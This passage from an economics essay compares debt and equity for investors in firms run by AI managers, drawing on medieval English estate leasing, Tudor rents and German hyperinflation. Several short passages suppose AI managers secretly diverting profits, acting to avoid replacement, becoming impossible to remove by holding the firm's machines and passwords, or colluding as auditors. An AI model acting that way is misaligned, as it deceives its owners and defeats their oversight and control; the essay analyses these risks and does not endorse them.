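|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Even chance of 0 or 190 | 95 | 40 | 55 |

The gamble lowers the firm's average earnings by 5, but it raises the manager's average from 20 to 55 and halves the lender's. Economists call this risk-shifting. Accurate accounts would not prevent it, because the manager hides nothing. The firm really does earn zero half the time.

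In a firm with no debt, a manager who owned half the shares would get 50 from the safe choice and 47.5 from the gamble, and would therefore make the safe choice. With these numbers, the manager prefers the gamble once the debt exceeds 10.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why large companies sell shares at all, when an entrepreneur could borrow nearly all the capital, keep all the equity and have the strongest possible reason to work hard. They answered that too much debt encourages excessive risk, and that beyond some point this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra effort. Clark (2017) summarises their argument in *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems*.

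Lenders who expect the gamble will charge for it. To receive 60 on average, a lender would need a promise of 120, which would leave the manager with an average of 35. If the manager could credibly promise to take the sure 100, a debt of 60 would be enough and the manager would keep 40. Borrowers therefore have a reason to accept covenants, which are loan terms that restrict what the firm may do. But a lender who can't understand an AI-run firm's decisions may not be able to tell whether the firm has broken them.

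An AI manager that does not keep the residual gains no money from the gamble, so its choice depends on its goal. If it is maximising the value of the shares, it will gamble as an owner would, while if it is maximising the firm's total earnings, it will take the sure 100. An AI manager that mainly wants to stay in charge might be as cautious as lenders would like, because a default could get it replaced. One that was secretly diverting money would in effect hold part of the residual, and the gamble might appeal to it if its plans required a large sum at once.

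It therefore matters who sets the AI manager's objectives. If humans held only bonds, the shareholders, who gain from the gamble, would normally choose the manager and its instructions.

### Shares that let their holders replace the manager

In the basic theory, a shareholder who never audits gets nothing. Zsuzsanna Fluck's *Optimal Financial Contracting* (1998) and Stewart Myers's *Outside Equity* (2000) explain how outside shareholders can get paid even if nobody can verify the profits. The manager pays dividends to avoid losing control of the firm.

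Suppose the shareholders can dismiss the manager at any time, and the firm's assets would be worth 500 to them if they did. If they can earn 6% a year elsewhere, they will leave the manager in place only if they expect a dividend of about 30 a year. The manager can keep everything above that, and the shareholders don't need to know how much it is. If organising the dismissal would cost them 100, they would get only 400, so the manager could cut the dividend to 24.

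This dividend is much like interest, but it can grow. If the assets' value without the current manager rose to 1,000, the dividend would have to rise from 30 to 60, while the payment on a bond would stay the same. Shareholders could therefore receive some of the firm's growth without auditing its accounts. They would get none of the profit that depended on the current manager's special abilities, because the firm would lose that profit if they dismissed the manager.

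In Fluck's model, shareholders need the right to dismiss the manager whatever the firm's results, and their shares must have no end date. If everyone knew the firm would close next year, the manager would take all the money in the final year. The shareholders would foresee this and dismiss the manager a year earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every year before that. Bonds can have an end date because the lender can seize assets if the firm misses the last payment.

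AI could strengthen the threat of dismissal. If other AI systems could run the firm equally well at short notice, the current one would have to pay out nearly everything the assets could earn. But if it were replaced by a copy of the same model, the copy might divert just as much, and an AI manager that controlled the firm's machines and passwords might be impossible to remove.

Votes would matter far more in a firm whose owners cannot check the accounts than in one with reliable accounts. Anthropic's Class A shares do not carry enough votes to make this threat credible without help from other holders.

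For humans choosing between bonds and shares, this challenges the case for bonds more seriously than random audits do. It works even when verification is impossible, as long as shareholders can take back the assets and use them without the current manager.

### Hidden effort

In some models, the investor can see what the firm produces but not how hard the agent worked. Debt is often the best contract here too, because the agent keeps everything above the fixed payment and so has a strong reason to earn more.

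Clark adds a limit on how much effort the agent can make. Once the agent's share of the upside is large enough to get full effort, a bigger share has no further effect, so the investor can keep the rest. The best contract is then debt plus a fraction of the equity. For example, if 70% of the upside is enough to get full effort and the debt is 80, a firm that earns 180 pays the investor 80 plus 30% of the remaining 100, or 110.

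In Clark's result, the investor's share of the equity shrinks as the agent's capacity grows. This implies that humans should hold more debt and less equity as AI managers become more capable, but only if the AI works harder when it keeps more of the proceeds. There is no need to give equity to an AI system that works equally hard for nothing. The result also assumes that both parties are indifferent to risk and that the investor can observe output, so it does not apply when nobody can check the accounts.

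Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (units of text) to spend on a task. The principal sees the quality of the result and pays the agent a share of its value. A constant cost of verifying each result affects whether delegating is worthwhile but does not change the best share. Suppose the agent will do no work for less than a 25% share. The best share is then 50%, and the principal gets a quarter of the highest value the language model could achieve. If verification costs more than that, the principal should not offer the contract.

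This is compatible with costly state verification, in which the cost of checking determines the form of the contract. Here the principal verifies every result, so no contract can save money by making some checks unnecessary.

Sreenivas and Larson also consider letting the agent pay a fixed fee and keep the full value of its work. This gives the agent exactly the right incentives, because it bears all the costs and gets all the benefits. The fee is a fixed claim, much like rent. But the advantage disappears if the contract cannot require payments from the agent, and an AI system with no money of its own could not make them.

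When the researchers tested the theoretical model on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, simple learning algorithms found contracts and responses close to the predicted ones. But the researchers had programmed the algorithms to maximise their own payoffs, so the tests could not show whether such payoffs would motivate an AI manager. They also told larger language models to maximise profit. These chose roughly the right AI model for each contract but spent too few tokens.

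Saig and colleagues let the user decide which work to inspect after seeing the results of rough initial tests. Using data from a coding benchmark, they found that the best policy depended on the cost of inspection. When inspections were cheap, it was best to inspect work that had passed all the initial tests. At higher costs it was better to inspect work that had failed all of them, and at the highest costs not to inspect at all. The inspections measured the quality of code, not the honesty of accounts, but the same pattern may hold for firms. If audits became cheap enough, investors might do best to audit the most successful years, which a lender under a standard debt contract never does.

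## Why did medieval lords turn to fixed rents?

English lords once had to choose between fixed and residual claims on farms whose earnings they could not easily see. In the thirteenth century and much of the fourteenth, the owners of great estates farmed part of most manors for themselves. This part, the demesne, was typically a quarter to a third of the land. The lord had a residual claim on it, keeping whatever it earned after costs. But a bishop or abbot might own dozens of manors in several counties, and had to rely on local managers to report what each had earned. Between about 1380 and 1420, most great estates stopped farming their demesnes and let them to tenants for fixed rents.

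Costly state verification would predict the move to fixed rents if checking the managers was expensive. But prices, wages and the law were also changing, and any of these changes could have led lords to do the same.

### How lords checked their managers

The reeve, usually a tenant of the manor, ran the demesne and accounted for it each year. A paid bailiff supervised the reeve, and a seneschal (or steward) supervised several manors. The *Seneschaucy*, an anonymous English treatise probably written between 1260 and 1276, sets out their duties. It says that the villagers should choose the best farmer among them as reeve, and that nobody should stay in the job for more than a year unless he proves profitable and honest. The bailiff should inspect the woods, crops and pastures every morning, and the seneschal should visit each manor two or three times a year.

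Much of the advice is about working out what a manor should have used or produced. The seneschal should have the demesne measured, because anyone who knows the acreage can tell whether the reeve has claimed for too much seed. One plough should cover 180 acres a year, including fallow, so the seneschal can also use the acreage to work out how many ploughs the manor needs. Nobody should skin a dead animal before a superior has inspected it, since a shepherd could otherwise pass off stolen sheep as dead by handing in their skins. The reeve should watch for threshers who leave with grain in their boots and pockets.

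At the end of the year, auditors heard the reeve's account using a method called charge and discharge. According to the University of Nottingham's *Household and Estate Accounting*, this was the most common form of accounting on landed estates until the mid-nineteenth century. The charge listed all the money the reeve should have received, the discharge listed what the reeve had spent or handed over, and the reeve owed the difference.

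In an example from Lancaster University, a reeve called Thomas Scayfe had received £18 10s 3d and delivered £16 18s 1d, so he owed £1 12s 2d. A pound contained 20 shillings (s), and a shilling contained 12 pence (d). Scayfe then had to answer for another 7s 8d because the manor court's records showed that he and another man had collected it.

Auditors could also charge a reeve for missing produce, which they valued at market prices and entered as a notional sale "at the audit". Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27337* (2017), a translation of a manorial account for 1357–58, includes 35s 2d for things sold at the audit, or about 7% of total receipts. Some or all of that was probably a charge for missing produce.

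The *Seneschaucy* also recommends that auditors hear complaints from anyone on the manor. It bars the seneschal from leading the audit, on the grounds that people should not judge their own actions. The auditors therefore had evidence that the reeve did not fully control, including the size of the fields, the court records and the neighbours' complaints. They also knew roughly what a well-run farm should produce. Owners of an AI-run firm might not know even roughly what it should produce, particularly if it did something no human firm had done.

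### How much did managers take?

Medieval writers often portrayed reeves as thieves. The reeve in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* secretly grows rich and pleases his lord by lending him the lord's own goods, and no auditor can catch him. Robert Carpenter's "Embezzlement Instructions" advises managers to hide the birth of lambs by reporting that the ewes were barren.

In *Could farm managers in the middle ages be trusted?*, the historian Jerome Gasson is more sceptical and finds little sign that fraud was more than sporadic and opportunistic, at least in the early fourteenth century. Auditors fined each manager about 10 to 15 times a year for overspending, which would have made it hard to profit from false accounts.

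These fines do not measure fraud, because many of them probably punished bad decisions and nobody can count the thefts that auditors missed. The auditors had a reason to portray managers as untrustworthy, since this helped justify their own wages. But they did not profit directly from the fines, and they changed their minds when a manager produced enough evidence.

Fraud was probably easiest on remote manors. In the 1350s, Elizabeth de Clare lived mainly in Suffolk, Essex and London but also owned manors in Dorset. She employed an official to help count the harvest on three of them. He colluded with other officials to steal grain worth just over £8, nearly four times his annual wage. At Wyke Regis, in the same region, the farm manager and his wife were accused of taking grain from the threshers. The official who helped count the harvest was supposed to be a check on the managers, and the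 same kind of collusion could make an AI auditor useless.

Later in the fourteenth century, auditors on some estates began to use fines to secure a minimum return. They implicitly allowed the manager to keep part of anything above that minimum. The lord made less in good years, but didn't need to monitor the manager as closely and found it easier to collect arrears.

This arrangement closely resembles a standard debt contract. It appeared while lords were still running their demesnes and paying the costs, so a wish to escape those costs cannot explain it. It is therefore perhaps the best evidence that lords valued a fixed payment because it required less checking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Gasson reports the practice only on some estates, and the arrangement might partly have been a disguised pay rise when good managers were scarce.

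### The move to leasing

*From Gutsherrschaft to Grundherrschaft* (Munro, 2011) collects historians' dates for the shift from direct management to leasing on individual estates. The turning point came around 1390 on Westminster Abbey's manors and in 1395 on the bishop of Worcester's. Ramsey Abbey's direct management collapsed during and just after the 1390s. The archbishop of Canterbury was leasing out most of his demesnes by 1400 and all of them by 1450.

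Some lords were leasing out land before the Black Death reached England in 1348. Rushton and Currie, in *Land Management and Custumal Diversity on the Estate of Mottisfont Priory*, find signs of leasing in a survey from about 1340. English lords had also leased widely before they switched to managing their land directly around 1200.

The bishops of Winchester, the richest in England, were relatively late to lease out their manors. They still farmed 18 of their 23 Hampshire manors directly in 1419–22 (Hare 2020, *Hampshire Agriculture in the Middle Ages*), but had stopped farming altogether by the end of the fifteenth century. Their accounts survive for most years from 1208 to 1454, making theirs the best-documented great estate in medieval England. In *Risk and Value in Medieval Leases*, Salter (2026) has transcribed about 500 of these accounts and traces the spread of leasing across 42 rural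 manors.

In 12 of the first leases, the lessee had been the manor's reeve. (Salter counted only identical names, so the figure is approximate.) Hidden earnings are one possible explanation. A reeve knew better than anyone what the demesne could produce, including any profit that had never reached the accounts, and so might have outbid an outsider for the right to keep the residual. But a reeve also lived nearby and knew the soil, which would have been an advantage even if every past account had been honest.

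The bishops started cautiously, with short leases. In the early fifteenth century, first leases of six, nine and then twelve years became standard, while renewals could last 20 or 40 years. A short lease limited the bishop's losses if he had set the rent too low or the lessee failed to pay, but it also gave the lessee little reason to invest in the land.

Eighteen leases, 12 of them a manor's first, ended with the bishop taking the manor back into direct management. This never happened after 1433, or on any manor that had been on lease for more than nine years. Salter concludes that the bishops' options had become limited.

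### Two leases at Crawley

Crawley in Hampshire, one of the manors that the bishop took back, had two very different leases. The first, from 1407–08, set the rent in grain instead of money. William Cuppere, the reeve, promised 60 quarters (a quarter was eight bushels) of wheat a year for twelve years, along with set amounts of barley and oats. Four local men guaranteed the agreement, including Thomas Cuppere, who had been reeve in 1397.

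The target quantities were very high. In the years before the lease for which accounts survive, the wheat harvest would have met its target in 3 years out of 13, the barley harvest in 2 out of 14 and the oat harvest in 1 out of 14. Each target was at least one standard deviation above the average harvest. Cuppere fell short, and the auditors valued the missing grain at market prices and added the amount to his debt, which reached £10 8s 6d. The lease ended after seven years, and the bishop's officials ran the demesne for the next 35 years.

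The second lease, in 1449, was for £6 13s 4d a year in cash. The lessee received seed and draught animals, which he had to return to the bishop when the lease ended, while the bishop kept the sheep. The first lessee, Will Sely, was another former reeve. John Cuppere took over on the same terms in 1465, followed by Henry Cuppere in 1491.

| | Lease of 1407–08 | Lease of 1449 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | 60 quarters of wheat, plus barley and oats | £6 13s 4d in cash |
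| Who paid for ploughs and the harvest | The bishop | The lessee |
| What the bishop had to check | Deliveries of three grains, and farming costs | Whether the rent arrived |
| Result | Growing arrears, ended after 7 of 12 years | Renewed on the same terms for over 70 years |

The first lease was nominally a fixed claim, but it saved the bishop very little checking. He still paid the main farming costs, so he had to know what they were. The target was also so high that Cuppere was likely to miss it in about three years out of four, and each shortfall had to go through the audit. In the earlier theory's terms, the bishop had set the face value so high that default, and therefore verification, became routine.

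Salter says we cannot know what Cuppere expected when he agreed to it, but that he could have made a profit only by raising yields. Alternatively, past reeves may have hidden some of the harvest, so that 60 quarters was less ambitious than it looked. Cuppere's debts are evidence against this, although a lessee who was still hiding grain would also have reported shortfalls.

The lease did offer some relief, since Cuppere owed only 50 quarters of wheat instead of 60 if the price rose above 6s 8d a quarter. High prices often meant poor harvests, and both sides could see the market price, so the payment could fall in a bad year without anyone measuring the crop. The bishop didn't necessarily lose by this, because once the price reached 8s, 50 quarters were worth £20, as much as 60 quarters at 6s 8d.

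The second lease seems to have been a clear success for the bishop. In the years before it, growing grain at Crawley had mostly lost money, largely because the harvest cost him at least £5 6s 9½d a year however much it produced. Afterwards he paid none of these costs and received £6 13s 4d.

If a tenant could pay that rent for decades on land that had produced no recorded profit, direct management must have been losing the bishop a lot of money. Salter offers explanations other than theft for at least some of the loss. The spending on the harvest looks like a customary obligation that nobody had been able to cut. Some studies suggest that peasants farmed about 10% more productively than lords did on large holdings, and by a wider margin on small ones. Peasant families also often had more labour than their own land could use. The bishop was probably losing more to waste and high costs than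 to theft, but a fixed rent protected him from all three.

### Falling prices and sticky wages

Munro explains the leasing movement mainly by a squeeze on profits. Between 1366–70 and 1421–25, English grain prices fell by 37% and consumer prices by 24%, which Munro attributes largely to a European shortage of gold and silver for coins. Wages did not fall with them. On the Winchester manors with good records, threshing rates peaked between the 1370s and the 1400s and stayed there until the figures end in the 1450s.

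Suppose a demesne sold grain for 100 and spent 70 on labour and other costs, for a profit of 30. If grain prices fell by 37% and costs did not change, it would sell the same crop for 63 and lose 7.

This explanation fits the timing particularly well. Most lords kept farming for 30 years or more after the 1350s, which suggests that the shortage of workers after the Black Death was not enough to make them stop. Munro argues that inflation after the plague kept grain prices high and real wages low until the 1370s. The squeeze began only when prices started to fall.

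A fixed rent would also have gained value as prices fell. When consumer prices drop by 24%, each pound buys about 32% more. A lord with a long lease at an unchanged rent would have received that gain at the tenant's expense. Munro suggests that tenants accepted the risk because they wanted more land and more freedom, including release from compulsory work on the demesne. Some lords may have leased simply because they were in debt or short of cash.

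Fenoaltea (1975), in *Authority, Efficiency, and Agricultural Organization in Medieval England and Beyond*, raises a serious problem for explanations based on prices and wages alone. Rents depend on prices and wages too. If the lord would lose 7 by farming the demesne, a tenant with the same costs would also lose 7 and would pay no rent. Lower prices make the land less valuable to lord and tenant alike, so they don't explain why a lord would prefer to rent it out.

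The land must therefore have been worth more to a tenant than to the lord. Unexpected deflation could benefit lords whose leases were already running, but a tenant who saw prices falling would have offered less for a new lease. In his notes, Fenoaltea points to the cost of supervising labour. A lord who takes a peasant's time has to make the peasant work hard, but if he takes a set amount of goods instead, he can leave the peasant to work out how to produce them. Paying by the piece helps only when the quality and quantity of the work are easy to see.

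In the example, suppose a tenant's family does half the work that the lord had to pay for, so the tenant's cash costs are 35 instead of 70. After selling the crop for 63, the tenant has 28 left, and could pay a rent of 10 and keep 18 for the family's work. This arrangement makes sense if the family has time to spare or works well without an overseer.

Munro and Fenoaltea are therefore more compatible than they might seem. High wages made hired labour less attractive to lords, and the cost of supervision helps explain why a tenant could do better than the lord. But Fenoaltea mostly addresses hidden effort rather than hidden earnings.

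### Incentives, security and risk

*Property Rights and Contract Form in Medieval Europe* (Volokh 2009) also focuses on hidden effort, and models the choice between leasing and direct management as a trade-off between incentives and insurance. A fixed rent rewards hard work, while a wage protects the worker from a bad harvest. Poor peasants need the protection more, so the model predicts that leasing will spread as living standards rise. This fits the timing reasonably well, because Munro finds that real wages began to rise in the 1370s.

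Volokh also partly credits the law, which made leases more secure. This probably helped because a tenant will pay more for a lease, and put more work into the land, if the lord can't easily end it early.

*My medieval paper*, Volokh's blog post about a draft of the paper, adds that the model explains why small landowners were more likely to manage their land directly, and why large landowners were more likely to lease out their small estates than their large ones. The cost of checking could produce the same pattern. A small landowner could watch the farm in person, while a great lord would spend about as much on sending auditors to a manor that earned £10 as to one that earned £50. So these facts can't show which explanation is right.

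Salter describes the leases as a transfer of risk, in which the lord gave up a volatile income for a fixed one. The bishops of Winchester had reasons to want steady cash, since they built a great deal and paid for colleges. But the transfer is strange if risk was the only reason for it, because a bishop with about 60 properties from London to Somerset could absorb a bad year on one manor far more easily than its tenant could.

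Peasants also seem to have been very cautious. Deirdre McCloskey estimated that they gave up about 10% of their output by scattering their plots, which reduced the danger of famine from one year in nine to one in 14. This is the same puzzle that Lacker raised about modern debt.

An owner who leased only to avoid risk should have expected a lower average income in exchange. But Salter takes the evidence from Crawley and a wider sample of manors to suggest that the bishops improved on their earlier returns. If so, leasing must also have reduced costs, waste or theft, or increased output.

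### How much can the difficulty of checking explain?

The difficulty of checking does not explain the timing well. Lords had been auditing reeves since the thirteenth century, and there is no good evidence that cheating suddenly became harder to detect around 1380. At most, checking became harder to afford as profits fell. In 1385, the treasurer of Winchester Cathedral Priory visited its manor of Wootton and took home £5 13s 4d. His stay cost the manor 5s 4d, or about 5% of that sum (Greatrex 1995, *The Reconciliation of Spiritual and Temporal Responsibilities*). If falling profits had halved the sum, the same visit would have cost over 9% of it.

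The cost of checking is somewhat better at explaining which manors lords leased first. If it mattered, lords should have leased distant manors early. The priory leased out Westwood, more than 50 miles from Winchester, from 1381, and was leasing at least three of its scattered Wiltshire demesnes by 1419. But between 1378 and 1405, one of its senior monks still rode every year to Woolstone, over 40 miles away, to arrange the sale of wool. The priory's officials also kept visiting their manors after leasing most of the demesnes, so fixed rents did not end supervision.

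Lords often leased out their fields long before their sheep. The bishop of Winchester leased the arable land at North Waltham in 1425, but Hare notes that the flocks were leased much later. A lord could count sheep, and one shepherd could look after several hundred, so flocks may have been easier to supervise than ploughing and harvesting. But the delay doesn't help to separate the explanations, because the prices of meat, dairy products and wool also fell less than grain prices, and sheep farming used less of the labour that had become expensive.

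The difficulty of checking is most useful for explaining why the rents were fixed. High wages might have persuaded lords to stop hiring workers and lease out their land, but lords could still have asked tenants for a share of the crop. A share would have spread the risk and let the lord benefit from good harvests, but someone would have had to measure every harvest, and tenants would have had less reason to work hard. Nearly all the Winchester leases were for fixed amounts of money. Three were for fixed amounts of grain, and these were short-lived.

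Falling prices and high wages probably explain most of why lords stopped farming when they did, while hidden earnings and hidden effort help explain why they took fixed rents instead. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributed. Hidden earnings alone seem to have been only a contributing cause, since Gasson's evidence suggests that audits kept theft fairly low for a long time.

Lords gained from leasing partly because tenants worked harder or had family labour to spare. An AI manager that already works as hard as it can would offer no such gain, which weakens the analogy with AI-run firms. But lords also had auditors who understood farming and could walk around the fields. If lords still found fixed payments attractive, owners who understand much less about their firms might have more reason to want them.

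### The lord still owned the land

Unlike a bondholder, a lord who leased out a demesne had the right to take the land back when the lease ended and set a new rent. This right is called the reversion.

Suppose a lender lends 200 for 12 years at 5% interest, and a lord leases out land worth 200 for 12 years at a rent of 10 a year. Both receive 10 a year. If the land doubles in value by the end, the lender gets back 200, while the lord has land worth 400 and can ask for a rent of 20. If the land halves in value, the lord has land worth 100, and the lender still gets back 200 as long as the borrower can pay. The lord's claim is fixed during each lease, but over the long run it is a residual claim on the value of the land.

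The reversion also let lords learn what the land could earn without auditing anyone, by asking what other people would pay for it. This would work best if several people knew the land well enough to bid, and it might fail if no one bid against the family already there.

Lords who charged fixed rents still had to check the condition of their land and buildings, although physical damage is easier to detect than false accounts. A tenant near the end of a lease could exhaust the soil or neglect the barns at the lord's expense. Waight (1995), in *The Hampshire Lands of Corpus Christi College, Oxford, and Their Management 1500-1650*, notes that absentee landlords had an interest in keeping up their property because new tenants would not readily lease a run-down estate.

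Lords did not always use the reversion much. At Crawley the rent stayed at £6 13s 4d for more than 70 years, so during that time the bishop's claim behaved much like a perpetual bond. Across the estate, the bishops never resumed direct farming on a manor that had been leased for more than nine years. Salter suggests that losing this option may have weakened their bargaining position, and finds few major changes to the terms of a lease once set. The bishops may have lost the option because they no longer had ploughs, workers or an experienced reeve on the manor, but this is a guess.

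The pattern lasted into the seventeenth century. *Estate Management in the Winchester Diocese Before and After the Interregnum* (Thomson, 2006) argues that the bishop and the cathedral both failed to make full use of their power over leases, either from neglect or from fear of the landed classes. A right to reset the rent is worth little to an owner who can't or won't find a different tenant.

Bondholders in an AI-run firm would not even have this right. When their bonds matured, they would get their money back and could lend it again only at the going interest rate, even if the firm had grown a hundredfold. To be in the lord's position, they would have to own something that the firm needed and could only rent, such as its machines.

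## What does inflation do to a fixed claim?

English lords had once lived on fixed rents, but they gave them up around 1200. In the twelfth century, the owners of great estates typically let each manor as a going concern for a fixed annual sum, and the lessee kept whatever else it earned. *The English Inflation of 1180–1220* (Harvey 1973) cites price tables in which corn, livestock and a few other goods doubled or trebled in price over those forty years. By the end, a lord whose rent had stayed the same could buy only a third to a half as much with it. Lords took their manors back and began to run them through reeves and bailiffs, and so they came to need auditors.

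### Did inflation drive lords back to farming?

Around 1200, the abbey of Bury St Edmunds let two manors to Solomon of Whepstead. Schofield's *Conversion of rents in kind and in labour into cash* records that he owed food twice a year for Elveden, and £23 a year in cash plus some hay for Ingham. If food prices had trebled, the food from Elveden would still have fed as many monks, but the cash from Ingham would have bought what less than £8 bought before.

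Harvey thought inflation caused a major restructuring. Barons kept up with prices by producing goods for sale on their own land. The king could not reorganise his estates in the same way, so he used his other rights more aggressively to raise money, and the resulting resentment led to Magna Carta in 1215.

Historians largely accepted this account for 25 years, but *The English Economy in the Age of Magna Carta* (2010) describes two serious challenges to it. Paul Latimer argued that nearly all the inflation happened between 1199 and 1204, too briefly and abruptly to explain such a sweeping change. J. L. Bolton argued that King John's heavy taxes and hoarding of coins caused deflation for much of his reign.

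A fixed rent loses as much under Latimer's dates, since a doubling of prices halves the rent's value whether it takes five years or forty. But a doubling or trebling over forty years is inflation of only about 2 or 3% a year, compared with 15 to 25% over five years. Lords would have noticed the faster rise at once, and could have asked for a higher rent when the lease ended. Fenoaltea's objection to explaining leasing by prices alone applies here too, because inflation raises a manor's value to a lessee as well as to the lord.

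Lords must therefore have had some further reason to farm for themselves. They may have expected prices to keep rising, or feared they could not remove a sitting lessee. Mulligan (2025) describes strong legal protection for tenants in this period, including novel disseisin, a court action for people who had recently lost possession of their land. Schofield also mentions a growing population, which would have made labour cheaper and food more expensive. Inflation probably made fixed rents unattractive, but it doesn't fully explain why lords began managing the land themselves instead of raising the rents.

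### How monks compared rents with profits

A lord choosing between a rent and a profit had to know what the profit was. The monks of Norwich Cathedral Priory were calculating it by the 1260s, and *Profit-and-Loss Accountancy at Norwich Cathedral Priory* (1962) reconstructs their methods. A manor's profit was roughly the money and produce it sent to the priory, minus any subsidy from the priory. The monks also calculated a separate figure for arable farming by subtracting income such as tenants' rents and court fines.

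After 1289 they also deducted the value of the labour services, meadow and pasture used in arable farming, and compared the result with a valuation of the land at so many pence an acre. This is close to opportunity cost, which is what the same resources could have earned in another use. On some manors, arable farming often showed a loss under the new method, which it had rarely done under the old one.

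In the 1330s the priory let several manors for fixed rents, so its records allow a comparison. The table gives annual amounts in decimal pounds.

| Manor | Profit when the priory ran it | Agreed rent | Average income under the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindolveston | 21.7 on average | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| Hindringham | 36.7 on average | 45.0 | 39.2 |
| Thornham | 9.9 in the best year | 14.7 | 10.6 |

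Leasing brought in more on all three manors, though the last column includes court income and arrears. But the rents looked fixed and still varied in practice. At Hindringham the lessee paid £45 in the first year, £15 in the fifth and a little over £18 in the sixth. Income from Thornham fell to about £8.

The comparison also depends on the prices the monks used. In some calculations they probably valued wheat at a customary 4s a quarter, which would have understated farming profits whenever the market price was higher. These records begin half a century after the great inflation, so they can't explain why lords took their manors back. But they show that a well-organised owner could work out whether a fixed rent was still a good deal, which would be much harder for the owner of an AI-run firm.

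### Tudor landlords with fixed rents

Fixed rents gained value while prices fell in the late Middle Ages, but an unchanged rent like the one at Crawley became a poor bargain for the landlord as prices rose in the sixteenth century. Elton, a historian of Tudor England, puts prices at about five and a half times their level a century earlier. That is an average rise of 1.7% a year, less than the 2% that many central banks now aim for.

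Custom often fixed the rents of tenants who held land under the rules of the manor, and many leases ran for decades. Landlords responded partly by charging entry fines, which were lump sums that a tenant paid on taking over a holding or renewing a lease. Suppose land could earn a rent of 40 a year, but the tenant owes only 10. At an interest rate of 5%, a new 21-year lease at the old rent saves the tenant about 385 in present value, so the landlord can ask for a fine of up to that amount.

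A fine made up for past inflation but not for inflation during the new lease. Fines also tempted the people who ran institutions to take cash at their successors' expense. A bishop could grant a very long lease at a low rent, keep the fine and leave the next bishop with almost nothing to collect.

Parliament tried to stop this with a law of 1571 that limited most leases granted by colleges and clergy to 21 years or "three lives", meaning until the last of three named people died. Landlords soon evaded the limit by granting new leases long before the old ones ran out, so a law of 1576 made a new lease void if the old one had more than three years left. Peng (2026) explains in *William Laud's Reform of Ecclesiastical Land Tenures* that leases for lives were still costly for the Church by the early seventeenth century, because people were living longer and prices kept rising, and that Archbishop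 Laud tried to replace them with leases for a fixed number of years.

It is hard to say how badly landlords did overall. Postles (2013) notes that historians used to write of a crisis of the aristocracy, whose members could do little as inflation accelerated after 1540. More recent work emphasises landlords and tenants who invested, expanded and did well. Inflation moved much of the land's income to whoever held a lease at the old rent. Some of these leaseholders did not farm the land themselves. Rhodes, writing in the *Agricultural History Review*, points out that the tenants named in manorial surveys had often sublet it. A tenant who paid 10 in rent and sublet for 40 had in effect acquired the residual claim.

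### Rents paid in corn

Another law of 1576 gave the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, along with Winchester and Eton, partial protection against inflation. Griffiths prints the text in *Enactments in Parliament Specially Concerning the Universities of Oxford and Cambridge*. Whenever a college let farmland, it had to take at least a third of the old rent in corn, valuing wheat at no more than 6s 8d a quarter and malt at no more than 5s. The tenant could deliver the corn or pay its current price in cash. Oxford colleges used the price of the best wheat and malt in Oxford on the last market day before the rent was due, and the other colleges used their own local markets.

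Suppose the old rent was £3. The tenant would now owe £2 in cash and three quarters of wheat, which were worth £1 at the official rate. If wheat rose to 26s 8d a quarter, the wheat would be worth £4 and the total rent £6.

These numbers match what Adam Smith reported two centuries later. In *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he cites the lawyer William Blackstone's estimate that the corn third of college rents was by then worth nearly double the other two-thirds. Smith inferred that the cash part had lost almost three-quarters of its value in corn. A £3 rent would have needed to rise to about £12 to keep up with wheat, so the Act preserved about half the rent's value, while an all-cash rent would have kept only a quarter.

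Some of this was compensation for earlier inflation. Wheat generally cost more than 6s 8d by 1576, so tenants owed more as soon as they signed new leases. William Beveridge's *Prices and Wages in England* reports that, until an investigation in 1630, Winchester College still valued its rent corn at the official rates in one of its accounts and recorded the difference from the market price as separate income.

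The arrangement protected colleges without requiring them to know what a tenant earned, because anyone could find out the price of wheat at the market.

Corn was a poor guide to the cost of living in any single year. Smith observed that its price could double from one year to the next, while wages and most other prices hardly changed. Corn also failed as a long-run hedge when its price fell. According to Magdalen College's *Estate administration*, corn rents had become a liability by the time an Act of 1858 abolished them.

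### How fast a fixed payment shrinks

At a constant inflation rate of i, a payment of 100 is worth 100/(1 + i)ⁿ in today's money after n years.

| Inflation per year | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (the Tudor average) | 84 | 60 | 19 |
| 3% | 74 | 41 | 5 |
| 10% | 39 | 6 | less than 0.01 |

With 3% inflation, a payment of 100 a year for 30 years buys about 35% less in total than it would with stable prices.

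Lenders who expect inflation will ask for more interest. If they expect 3%, a loan at 5% gives them a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of about 2%. So lenders lose mainly from unexpected inflation. But even expected inflation erodes the savings of people who live off bonds if they spend all the interest. A bond of 1,000 at 5% pays 50 a year, and with 3% inflation the holder has to save about 30 of that to preserve the value of the capital.

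Shares offer some protection, because a firm's earnings tend to rise with prices. In the earlier example of a firm that earns 100 and owes a lender 50, if all prices doubled, the lender would still receive 50, while the outside shareholder's income would rise from 25 to 75. Measured in the old prices, the lender's income would have halved to 25 and the shareholder's would have risen to 37.5.

If a dishonest manager hides 60% of the profit, prices would have to triple before the shareholder caught up with the lender, which would take 37 years at 3% inflation. So a bondholder can lose a great deal to moderate inflation and still do better than a shareholder whom the manager is robbing, at least if the firm isn't growing in real terms.

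### German bondholders, 1914–1925

Very high inflation can wipe out a fixed claim. A US dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. At the end of the First World War, the German government owed its own citizens and institutions about 154 billion marks. By the time it stabilised the currency, the whole debt was worth about 0.15 pre-war marks. Companies and homeowners could also pay off their debts with almost worthless money.

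Legally, many of these debtors had not defaulted, since they had paid the number of marks they had promised. Creditors protested, and the courts began to reject the principle that one mark was always equal to another. In July 1925, new laws restored part of what creditors had lost:

- Mortgage lenders generally recovered 25% of the original gold value.
- Holders of industrial bonds recovered 15%. Those who had bought before July 1920 got another 10% as a right to share in profits.
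- Holders of government bonds who had bought before July 1920 could recover 12.5%, but the government chose which bonds to repay by lot, over 30 years. Later buyers got 2.5%, and no interest until Germany had settled its war reparations.

Even the most favoured of these creditors lost three-quarters of their money. Share prices also collapsed in real terms during the inflation but partly recovered, because the companies still had their factories and had shed most of their debts.

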